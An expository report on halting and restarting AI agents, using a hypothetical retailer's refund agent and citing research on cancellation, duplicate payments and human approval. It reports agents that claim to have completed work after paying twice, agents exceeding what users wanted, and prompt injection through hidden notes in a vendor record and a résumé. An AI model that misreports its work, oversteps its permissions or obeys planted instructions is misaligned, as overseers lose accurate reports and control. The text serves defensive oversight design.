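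A halt can also cover less than the person who ordered it expects. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks that can pause an agent for approval before it acts. When the agent proposed two actions in the same step and only one needed approval, all five paused that action and ran the other. If the retailer's agent proposed a supplier payment together with an email confirming it, the email would go out while the payment waited for approval. Even if the finance manager refused the payment, the supplier would already have been told to expect it.

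How often an action escapes the pause depends on how the model plans. When Khan ran live models in unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs, and it happened every time the model put the two actions in one step. In a more natural set of customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem didn't appear. It is probably uncommon in ordinary use, but the company can't rule it out just because the agent has behaved well for a month.

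When the supervisor doesn't yet know the cause, it makes sense to halt all payments first and narrow the halt later. Customers wait longer for their refunds but still get them.

### Immediate and orderly halts

An immediate halt stops the agent wherever it is in its work. An orderly halt stops new work and lets the harness bring current work to a tidy end. Engineers have long made this distinction for machines, and Perez cites a machinery standard that separates cutting power immediately from making a controlled stop and then cutting power. An escalator's ordinary "glide stop" slows the steps gradually, while its emergency button stops them at once and can throw riders off balance. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can itself release toxic gas, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed sequence.

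The retailer's agent has a milder version of the plant's problem. A refund involves at least two changes, one at the payment processor and one in the retailer's order records. If the supervisor kills the harness between them, the customer has the money but the order still appears unrefunded, so a later run could pay again. An orderly halt would let the harness record the refund before closing. The aim is a safe state, in which the halted agent and its unfinished work can do no further harm.

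An orderly halt takes longer and relies on the software that is being halted. If an attacker has taken control of the agent or its harness, the supervisor should revoke the credentials at once and repair the records by hand, because the attacker could use any time the agent is given to finish. For an ordinary fault, such as a misread returns policy, the harness could refuse new claims, finish recording refunds it has already sent, and shut down. A separate program should kill the harness if it hasn't finished within, say, 60 seconds. Ordinary code should carry out these closing steps, since a model might send the remaining refunds as a way of finishing its work.

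According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), once the harness accepts a stop, no tool may start and no new request may go to the model. The harness must also stop the agent's helpers and withdraw any open approval requests. For example, if the supervisor halts the retailer's agent at 5:00 while a $200,000 payment is waiting in the finance manager's queue, her approval at 5:10 must not release the payment.

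Even a carefully designed stop can fail because of timing. A harness that checks for a stop once per step does little extra work, but it may let a tool call run after the stop is issued. Checking before every tool call and every request to the model closes that gap, and the extra checks are a small burden when each call moves $150. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends testing a stop at every phase, including in the middle of a tool call and while an approval request is open. It advises repeating the tests most exposed to timing errors thirty times, because a single successful test can miss a fault that depends on a fraction of a second.

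### A refund already sent to the bank

Suppose the supervisor halts the agent at 3:00. Two seconds earlier, the harness sent a $150 refund to the payment processor, which accepted it and passed it to the bank. The refund is an in-flight action, one that the agent has already sent to another system when the halt arrives. Stopping the model, the harness or its server no longer affects it.

Khan defines the moment that matters as the point after which the tool can't revoke the action by itself. Before the processor accepts the refund, the harness can simply discard it. Afterwards, the retailer has to ask for the money back, which is a new action that the processor, the bank or the customer may refuse. If the supervisor kills the harness after it sends the request but before it receives the reply, the retailer's log contains no result, although the customer may well have been paid. Until someone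 looks up the refund at the processor, the retailer should record its status as unknown, because a restarted model that is told the refund failed may send another.

Software can report a halt as complete while such actions are still running. Khan tested six widely used open-source frameworks with small programs that used no model. Each program wrote a log entry at the point where a real tool would have acted irrevocably, so Khan could see whether anything happened after the framework had reported a halt. When tools ran in separate threads (parallel lines of execution within one program), a cancelled run's action could still take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation to the caller.

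One framework rejected a time limit on a tool that it couldn't cancel. Another kept the caller waiting past the deadline while the action went through, and others reported a timeout before the action went through. Rejecting the limit is the best of these behaviours because the developer learns in advance that it wouldn't work. Khan's programs show that the faults exist but not how often they affect companies, though a collection of 13 public incident reports confirms that cancellation has failed in practice.

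Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every consequential action must pass through. Once a run is cancelled, the gate refuses its remaining actions. It blocked every type of failure Khan had measured in all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change. This result holds only if no action can reach the outside world without passing the gate, so the retailer's refund credentials should be kept only in the gate.

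Zhu and Wang examine what happens when a task has already passed work to several other systems. In their example, an operator receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes its access token, and sees its process exit. All three observations are true, but the task can still act through a message it had already queued for a remote worker. At the retailer, the same thing could happen with refunds the agent had scheduled for the evening.

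Zhu and Wang propose giving each grant of authority a version number. When the company halts the agent, it retires the current version, say 7, so that nobody can issue new authority under it. Every service that can carry out a protected action then installs a fence, a rule that refuses requests made under version 7. A refund that the agent scheduled before the halt would then fail because it would still carry the old number. In their tests, late actions went through when the operator had only cancelled the task or only retired the authority, and failed when the receiving service also had a fence. The tests did not use real outside providers, so they support the method's logic more than its practicality.

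The retailer can't put a fence at the bank, just as it couldn't put approval checks there. For such gaps, Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts: the authority is finished, it is still live, or the evidence can't settle which. The passage of time alone never turns the third verdict into the first. A stop screen that shows only "running" and "stopped" hides the third possibility, so the supervisor who sees "stopped" at 3:01 could reasonably assume that no more money will leave.

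Perez suggests reducing the problem by delaying the point when an action becomes irreversible. Perez wants the law to require this delay for specified actions, but a company can adopt one itself. If the retailer held each refund for an hour before sending it to the processor, a halt would stop about 42 refunds, worth $6,300 in total. The hold needs nobody's approval, and most customers would hardly notice the extra hour.

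### Revoking credentials and blocking a relaunch

A halted agent may start again without anyone deciding to restart it. Many servers automatically relaunch a program that has crashed, and a scheduled job may start a new run every hour. If the supervisor ends the harness's process at 3:00, a new copy could be sending refunds again by 3:01.

Revoking credentials guards against this, because the new copy can't pay anyone. It works best if the agent has its own credentials. The NCSC recommends giving each agent a distinct identity, with only the permissions it needs and credentials that last as short a time as possible. If the refund agent shares an account with the retailer's customer-service staff, the supervisor can't cut off the agent without cutting off the staff. Short-lived credentials also limit the damage from an unnoticed fault, provided the harness can't renew them without some sign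 that supervision is working.

The agent may have used its original credential to obtain others. Zhu and Wang point out that revoking the original doesn't necessarily revoke the others, or stop a service that has already accepted work and won't check the credential again. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. The retailer can get much of the benefit more easily by forbidding the agent to create credentials.

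Some commercial products now combine these controls. The same paper describes OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to other systems. When someone restarts a sandbox, OpenShell issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones, so a leftover copy of the agent can't use them. Deleting the sandbox cuts off the program that supervises the agent, and the frozen agent can't resume. These features control the agent and its copies but don't cancel a refund that the processor has accepted.

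The retailer should also record the halt somewhere the agent can't edit. The harness would check this record whenever it starts and exit unless an authorized person has cleared it. The scheduler and the crash-recovery program should check it too, since otherwise they would keep launching copies that immediately quit.

A badly timed kill can leave an agent's work running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a run that is killed just after it takes a lock, a marker that prevents a second copy from starting, but before it is ready to respond to a shutdown signal. Its command keeps running, and the lock stays in place and may block a legitimate new run. Whoever checks the halt should look for surviving commands as well as the agent itself.

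### Noticing, deciding and taking effect

The delay between a fault and a halt is the time it takes to notice the problem, decide to act, and have the halt take effect. Suppose the agent begins sending every refund to the wrong account at its usual pace of one every 86 seconds. An alert goes off at the tenth wrong refund, about 13 minutes after the first. The supervisor spends six minutes checking the accounts before pressing the button, and the halt takes another 30 seconds. By then 14 refunds totaling $2,100 have gone out, ten by the time of the alert and four while the supervisor was checking. None went out in the last 30 seconds, so a faster button would not have reduced the loss.

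The balance changes if the fault also makes the agent run fast. At one refund a second, the alert comes within ten seconds. The six minutes of checking then cost $54,000, and the final 30 seconds cost $4,500. A limit in the harness of one refund every 20 seconds, still more than four times the normal pace, would reduce the total loss from $60,000 to $4,350. Limiting an agent's speed can therefore make a human halt useful, and is probably cheaper than training the supervisor to decide in seconds.

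Vendors tend to advertise the last part of the delay. NVIDIA states that Sentry, its hardware design for monitoring agents, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. Sentry runs on a system separate from the agent's, so a compromised agent can't easily tamper with it. But an agent that refunds the wrong payee doesn't cross any boundary, because it uses a permitted tool to send a permitted amount. A person or another system has to recognize that the payee is wrong.

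To help staff notice faults, the NCSC advises near-real-time access to records of what the agent does. It also suggests running early experiments in office hours and moving to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective. The retailer processes refunds around the clock, so a fault at three in the morning could last until the day shift arrives. The company could hold night-time refunds until the morning or pay someone to watch the agent overnight.

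A company can decide faster whether to halt an agent if it has already settled who has the authority to do so. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC had already advised organisations to work out before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong. The retailer could add a rule about evidence, for example that three refunds to one account within an hour justify a halt without further checks. The supervisor would sometimes halt an agent that was working properly and delay some refunds, but wouldn't have to prove a fault while the agent kept issuing refunds.

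Reminding people of their right to stop an agent may also help. After the fatal escalator accident in Massachusetts, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders about the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, someone used the stop within about two minutes, Perez reports. One rescue isn't enough to establish that the campaign caused the change, but the button was there both times.

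### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez has tried to measure how often halts happen in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. Its May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents from 2003 onwards. Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the remaining 1,400 independently. Each model read the same summary and news reports for an incident and recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. The answers on whether AI was central ruled out 187 incidents, leaving 1,213.

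No stop occurred in 972 of these incidents, about 80%. Under the coding rules, only an interruption of the system's operation counts as a stop, so a lawsuit or a repair after the harm was complete doesn't qualify. Of the 241 incidents with a stop, a technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32. In 76, a company withdrew its own product, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its first racist posts. Orders from regulators or courts and cutoffs by platforms or cloud providers stopped the systems in the rest.

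Perez then classified the 972 incidents without a stop by what was lacking. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but absent. The technology was missing in 126 of those. In the other 506, legal or institutional authority was missing, so someone could technically have halted the system but nobody had the power to require it. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, which courts in the United States continued to use after researchers had documented its errors and racial skew.

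The models' answers needed a good deal of human judgment. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled some disagreements personally and the rest by rules fixed before the full set was resolved. Those rules generally decided close cases against Perez's thesis. Perez also re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, deliberately choosing hard ones, and changed the answers for five.

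The 80% figure probably overstates how rarely people stop AI systems in general. If a supervisor catches a fault after two refunds, the press doesn't report it, so the case never reaches the database. Many entries also involve deepfakes, where the harm comes from a finished video and there may be no running system left to halt.

Deepfakes affect the 506 figure even more. The coding rules automatically classed AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because what was missing was a duty to take it down. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Someone who sees reliable screening of such content as a technical problem would class many of those cases as technical gaps instead. The finding that legal authority was usually missing therefore depends partly on how the cases were classified.

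The result for agentic systems is different and depends less on the deepfake rule. Perez counts a system as agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision. Stops were more common for these systems, at 32% of incidents against 18% for non-agentic ones. In 30 of the 35 agentic cases where a stop was possible but absent, the gap was technical. Of those 30, fifteen involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. Perez also warns that the models agreed less often about autonomy than about what had stopped a system. Six cases are too few to establish much about agents like the retailer's, but a technical gap is the more plausible weakness there because the company already has the authority to halt its own agent. It may lack a button that also stops the helpers, the scheduled refunds and the second copy of the harness.

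## Who may restart a halted agent, and on what evidence

Suppose the operations supervisor halts the retailer's agent because 14 refunds seem to have gone to the wrong account. The supervisor needs only a suspicion, since a mistaken halt just delays about 42 refunds an hour. The head of risk, who decides when the agent restarts, has to vouch that the fault won't recur. If the head of risk is wrong, the losses begin again, and staff may watch the agent less closely because someone has just declared it safe.

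### Halting on suspicion, restarting on proof

Aviation regulators require less evidence to ground an aircraft than to return it to service. On 13 March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. As Perez recounts, it acted within days of the second crash, before anyone had established a cause. The agency lifted the order 20 months later, and authorities in other countries carried out their own reviews, FlightGlobal (2020) reported.

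The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required corrective action on existing aircraft "before further flight", as well as new pilot training and maintenance. The fleet did not return to the air immediately because the FAA still had to approve each US airline's revised training programme, according to AINonline's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020).

The FAA set no date for the return and didn't make it depend on a completed accident investigation. Perez finds the same pattern in the 2013 grounding of the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents. Airlines could resume flights once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. In both cases the operators had to show that they had removed the risk.

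The head of risk can use the same test. Suppose the agent had started taking refund account numbers from customers' emails. Restricting refunds in the harness to the card that paid for the order would remove the risk, even if nobody learns why the model changed its behaviour. A few correct refunds in a trial run would be much weaker evidence, because the fault may be intermittent. The company has to write its own standard, since Perez finds no AI law that settles who may authorize a restart or on what evidence.

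### Silence keeps the agent halted

The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which Perez consulted in the London Transport Museum's library, did not allow a driver to take silence after a warning to mean that the line was clear. Guards, gatekeepers and many other workers carried detonators, small explosive charges that they could clip to the rail and that went off when a wheel passed over them. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

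Some agent designs have the opposite default. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause that lasts until a stated condition is met, with an optional time limit after which the agent resumes anyway. Its example is an automatic recheck of permissions before a high-impact action, where a short time limit may be tolerable. If the retailer put such a time limit on a halt, refunds would restart whenever the head of risk didn't answer a message in time.

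Restarting a halted agent should require someone to act. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) tests a similar requirement in software that several agents use to cooperate. An agent that has been shut down must stay excluded until it enrols again, even if the shared software restarts. The researchers' repair enforced this exclusion both while the software was running and after a restart. The retailer would also have to prevent its agent from enrolling itself, so only the head of risk should be able to clear the halt record.

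### Preserving the evidence and the halt

Before anyone makes repairs, staff should copy the logs, the agent's conversations, its saved state and its work queue to storage that the agent can't alter. Restarting the harness may overwrite the last saved state, and the repairs will change the order records.

The logs may be wrong, since software can report a halt while an action is still running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a test in which a user interrupted a 30-second command three times, and each time the harness reported a halt while the command was still running.

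Someone also has to make sure that the halted system stays halted. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, relying on hand brakes and air brakes to hold it. Perez recounts that the lead locomotive later caught fire and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. That left nothing to supply the air brakes. The hand brakes alone couldn't hold the train, and it rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on securing parked trains.

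The retailer could make a similar mistake if an engineer sees on Wednesday evening that the refund job is failing because its credentials no longer work, and renews them without knowing that the agent was halted. Anyone who maintains the system therefore needs to see that the agent is halted and which safeguards are keeping it halted.

### How a careless resume pays a supplier twice

Staff next need a list of the work that was in progress at the halt, and they should build it from the bank's and the payment processor's records as well as the harness's own. Suppose the harness sent the bank an approved $200,000 payment to the packaging supplier two seconds before the halt. The halt stopped the harness before the bank's reply arrived, so the log shows an approved payment with no result, and the retailer's records still show the invoice as unpaid.

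If someone simply resumes the agent, the harness reloads its last saved state, from just before the payment. It finds a valid approval and an unpaid invoice, and sends another $200,000. Its final check that the invoice is unpaid doesn't stop the second payment, because the harness never recorded the first. The approval's single-use number doesn't stop it either if the harness restored its list of used numbers along with everything else, so that list has to be stored outside the saved state.

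If a restarted agent sends a bank the same request again, the bank may not recognize it as a repeat. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that an agent restored from a saved state words its requests slightly differently from before, so the receiving service treats them as new. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll an agent back. In a small experiment in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), all 10 trials that restored an agent from a saved state produced duplicate transactions, while none of the 10 trials without a restore did.

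An obvious precaution is to ask the bank whether the first payment went through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this kind of check in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. The requests in the study timed out or returned errors, but a killed harness leaves the same uncertainty. When a request had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked first, and they repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56% of episodes because the check found nothing, and the original then took effect as well.

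More careful checking can't fully solve this. Li proves it by comparing two situations, one in which the original request will never arrive and one in which it will arrive after the agent stops waiting. Every check gives the same answer in both until the request arrives, so any procedure that always completes the payment in the first situation will pay twice in the second. Waiting works if there is a known limit on the delay. When every late request took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to the correct result in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour led to the correct result in only 84%.

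A better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label sent with a request. The service acts on each key at most once, so repeating a request with the same key does nothing. When Li made every simulated service accept such keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. The retailer's harness should therefore create the keys, one per invoice, and keep them outside the saved state.

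Nobody should rely on the agent's own account of what it paid, because the agent reported completing the task in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate payment.

### Deciding what to do about an unknown payment

In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) tested four ways for a replacement program to recover a single simulated refund. In some cases the refund had gone through but the confirmation was lost, and in others the permission to pay had been withdrawn before the replacement took over. They ran 42 cases for each method on LangGraph and the same 42 on Temporal, two systems that preserve long-running work across crashes. The results were identical, so the table gives the counts for only one system.

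| What the replacement did | Refund sent twice | Result left unknown | Cases handled correctly, of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the refund again with a new key | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| Checked its permission, then sent the refund again with a new key | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Sent the refund again with the original key | 9 | 0 | 31 |
| Looked up the earlier refund and never sent it again | 0 | 6 | 42 |

The nine duplicates with the original key occurred where the payment service didn't recognize keys or no longer stored them, so the retailer needs to know how long its bank and processor keep them. Looking up the earlier refund was the only method that never failed, but it left six cases unresolved. The replacement that checked its permission to pay still sent six refunds twice, so permission isn't enough to prevent duplicates. The counts can't show how often these problems occur in practice, because the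 researchers chose the cases and wrote the recovery methods and the simulated payment services.

Marla and Bhatnagar conclude that anyone resuming work must establish whether a new payment is authorized now, whether an earlier one could still go through, and whether there is lasting evidence of what happened. A search that finds no earlier payment doesn't rule one out, since the payment may not have arrived yet. If the bank can't confirm what happened to the $200,000, the head of risk can let refunds resume but should keep that invoice blocked.

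The search needs only permission to read. In the experiment, permission to look up past refunds remained valid after permission to send new ones was withdrawn. The retailer can do the same by giving its staff read-only access to the processor's records while the agent's payment credentials stay revoked.

### Repairs and new credentials

Once the bank confirms that the packaging supplier has its money, staff only need to mark the invoice paid. For the 14 refunds, they have to ask the processor to recover the $2,100, and the customers who should have received it are still owed their refunds. A person should authorize and make each correction, because the agent could repeat the original mistake.

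The restarted agent should receive new credentials, because reactivating the old ones would also revive any leftover copy of the agent and any refunds scheduled before the halt. Under Zhu and Wang's numbering scheme, the agent would return under version 8.

### Approvals from before the halt

Unused approvals that the finance manager gave before the halt should lapse, because the manager judged those payments partly on evidence that a faulty agent had collected. Once the agent is running again, it can submit new requests based on current invoices. The finance manager should also reconfirm the standing approval for refunds up to $150, which was based on the assumption that the agent could identify the right account.

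The harness should delete old approvals itself, because relying on the agent to notice that an approval has lapsed is risky. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports banking tests in which each of three models acted on an old target in four of 16 episodes after approval had been withdrawn.

The agent also needs an accurate account of what the halt did. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a fault in which a stop closes an open approval request and the harness sends the model a message that the request was denied and shouldn't be retried. A resumed agent could then leave a legitimate invoice unpaid for weeks, although nobody had refused it. The guide recommends separate messages for actions that nobody refused, actions that never ran and actions that didn't finish.

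A resumed workflow can also skip approved actions. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* examined a version of CrewAI that recorded approvals correctly but, after a pause in certain branching workflows, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. After a fix to how the software restored its place in the workflow, it carried out all 672. Whoever checks the retailer's restart should therefore look for missed payments to suppliers as well as duplicate ones.

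### Resuming from saved state or starting afresh

Resuming from saved state preserves half-finished work, but some frameworks repeat part of it. Khan found that LangGraph, in both its Python and JavaScript versions, reruns a paused step from the beginning, so an action taken earlier in that step happens twice. LangGraph's documentation mentions this. Three other frameworks Khan tested, from LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI, didn't repeat completed work.

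Saved state may also preserve whatever caused the fault, such as a customer's message that misled the agent. The retailer's refunds are short and independent of one another, so it makes sense to restart the agent without its saved state and give it a new list of unpaid claims that staff have checked against the processor's records. A job that has run for three weeks may be worth resuming from a state saved before the fault began.

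Because these choices carry different risks, permission to restart should specify which one it covers. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) proposes "continuation authority", which is permission to continue from a particular saved state by a particular route, such as retrying or making a new plan. The system can also withhold permission and leave the agent stopped. Under this rule, if the head of risk authorized a fresh start with the checked list of claims, nobody could use that decision to reload Wednesday's saved state.

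*AuthorityLens* (2026) divides permissions in a similar way in its test tasks for agents that operate computer systems. One grant lets the agent restart a single named service but not change its code or configuration, while other tasks use separate grants for draining work from a server and reopening a log. Research designs like these are the clearest treatments of resuming as its own permission. Amazon's Step Functions comes close because it has separate credentials for resuming a workflow, but those credentials release one step that was waiting for an answer and don't show that a faulty agent is fit to run again.

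### Returning with fewer permissions

The agent can return in stages, as Anthropic's Fable 5 model did in mid-2026 after a US government order led the company to withdraw it. On the first day, the retailer's agent might only propose refunds, which staff would check and send. On the second, it could send up to 100 itself, subject to the one-hour hold that leaves time to cancel them. It would then regain full permissions if staff had found no errors.

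A clean trial is stronger evidence against a common fault than a rare one. If the fault affects one refund in 50, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one bad refund. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is only about 10%. A trial of this size can catch a common fault, but for a rare one the head of risk has to rely mainly on evidence that the repair removed the cause. Someone also has to check all 100 refunds, which would take an hour and 40 minutes at a minute each.

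The head of risk should decide in advance what would end the trial. If the rule is that a single refund to the wrong account halts the agent again, nobody has to argue about whether one error is acceptable when one happens.

### Whether the person who halted must agree

US workplace rules give the person who stops a machine considerable control over when it restarts. A worker who services a machine locks its power cutoff so nobody can start it while their hands are inside. Under the lockout rule of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, the employee who applied the lock must be the one to remove it. A February 2000 OSHA letter, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, calls "one person, one lock, one key" the preferred practice.

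The rule has an exception for a worker who isn't available. The employer may then have the lock removed, but only with training and a documented procedure that is as safe as removal by the worker. The employer must also verify that the worker isn't at the facility.

The retailer's supervisor may be in a similar position to the worker. If the supervisor is halfway through correcting order records by hand, a restarted agent could refund the same orders again. The supervisor may also know something that isn't in the logs, such as what a customer said on the phone. Requiring the supervisor's consent would prevent a finance manager who wants five suppliers paid by the end of the day from ending the halt alone.

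But if only the supervisor who halted the agent could approve its restart, a halt at ten in the evening could last until that supervisor returned at nine the next morning, making about 460 refunds worth $69,000 late. The supervisor may also be unable to judge whether an engineer has repaired the fault. If approving the restart means sharing the blame for a second failure, a cautious supervisor could refuse indefinitely, or hesitate to halt the agent next time. By comparison, a rider who presses an escalator's stop button is not expected to approve its return to service.

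The lockout rule protects someone still working inside the machine, so requiring the consent of whoever halted an agent before any restart probably goes too far. The retailer could require the head of risk to ask the supervisor what prompted the halt, and record the answer, before deciding whether to restart the agent. A supervisor still repairing records could place a separate hold on the affected orders, which only that supervisor could remove unless the company followed a written exception like OSHA's. The supervisor on duty would also keep the right to halt the agent again immediately, without the agreement of the person who restarted it.

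A halt caused by a false alarm should be quicker to lift. If the supervisor finds at 3:04 that the 14 refunds went to a business customer that had returned 14 items, there would be no point in waiting for a full investigation. The company could let the supervisor ask an on-call deputy of the head of risk to confirm the explanation and lift the halt. The deputy would still have to check for payments that were being processed at 3:00, because even a mistaken halt can leave the $200,000 transfer without a recorded result.

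## How well people approve and how well they intervene

Pre-authorization works only if the finance manager examines what she approves, and stop-go authority works only if the supervisor notices trouble and acts on it. Researchers have tested approvers directly, though these were mostly programmers, paid testers and volunteers. There is less evidence on people with the authority to stop, and the most striking figures come from aviation.

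### How users treat permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful user would also approve 97. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules cover a whole programming language, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing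 any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that they think harder about a whole piece of work than about one step, which is a reason for the retailer to show the finance manager the day's five supplier payments on one screen. The 39% doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans, since some users probably just want a different one.

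### Planting bad requests among good ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

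Fatigue could explain that decline, but testers who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, so part of the decline may come from quick clickers making up more of those still answering. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than a finance manager would be. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

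People did much better in an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 belonged to the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most of them approved and many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%. They took about eight seconds per decision.

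Another group of 35 first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions, or 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were later asked about. Perhaps people who have written a rule feel they have already done the checking, but the experiment can't establish that. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully random. Participants in all the groups reported high control over the assistant, including the group that blocked least, so the retailer shouldn't judge its approval process by how confident the approvers feel.

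An approver's judgment also depends on what the approval prompt shows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a prompt that shows only this last step looks harmless.

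The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided them among four versions of the approval screen.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
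| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last rearrangement may have helped too. Unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower after adjustment, but this estimate is uncertain, with a range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Neither of the two fullest screens worked well when a violation depended on several linked steps, and participants approved seven of 30 such requests with each.

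These results probably overstate how well approvers catch unsafe requests, because half the requests were unsafe. A finance manager who sees one bad invoice in several hundred has much less reason to be suspicious. The high share of unsafe requests may also have made people refuse too much. If approvers refused 14% of legitimate requests, as participants with the last screen did, they would turn down about 140 of the retailer's refunds every day.

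### When the agent itself misleads its user

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. To study its effects, Li, Dai and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. In one scenario, a hidden note in a résumé manipulated the agent helping participants choose the best job applicant. Only 8.6% of participants noticed a problem and 2.7% identified the attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could perceive AI risks.

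Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. Li and colleagues think the experts' knowledge led them to trust the agent's process and pay less attention to the content it produced. Many warnings backfired because users took them as a sign of openness and trusted the agent more. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and made it easy to check the facts. An "AI can make mistakes" banner above the packaging supplier's invoice would therefore do little. A screen that stops the finance manager and shows the old and new account numbers side by side is more likely to help.

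### Automated reviewers

Anthropic ran the testers' dangerous commands through auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The tired testers had stopped only six commands that auto mode let through, so using both would have raised the total only to 943.

The automated reviewer did slightly worse on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which its model had gone further than an employee wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them, about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the shared history. The sample includes only actions that somebody refused or a later check flagged, so it doesn't show how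 the reviewer handles cases that nobody noticed. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. At that rate it would wrongly block four of the retailer's refunds a day, few enough for a person to examine.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users may choose their mode according to the work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs. Some outside testing also supports auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, and the share that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

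An automated reviewer that only refers cases to a person is still limited by the person's weaknesses. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model decided which of the 18 actions the 44 participants needed to see. It showed them all seven overreaching actions, and they blocked 53.9% of these, no better than the people who had reviewed everything, although they faced only ten prompts each instead of 18. If the retailer's software finds that a payee's account doesn't match the supplier records, it should refuse the payment and require a new request, because a warning with an "approve anyway" button would leave the decision to a person who has probably seen many false alarms.

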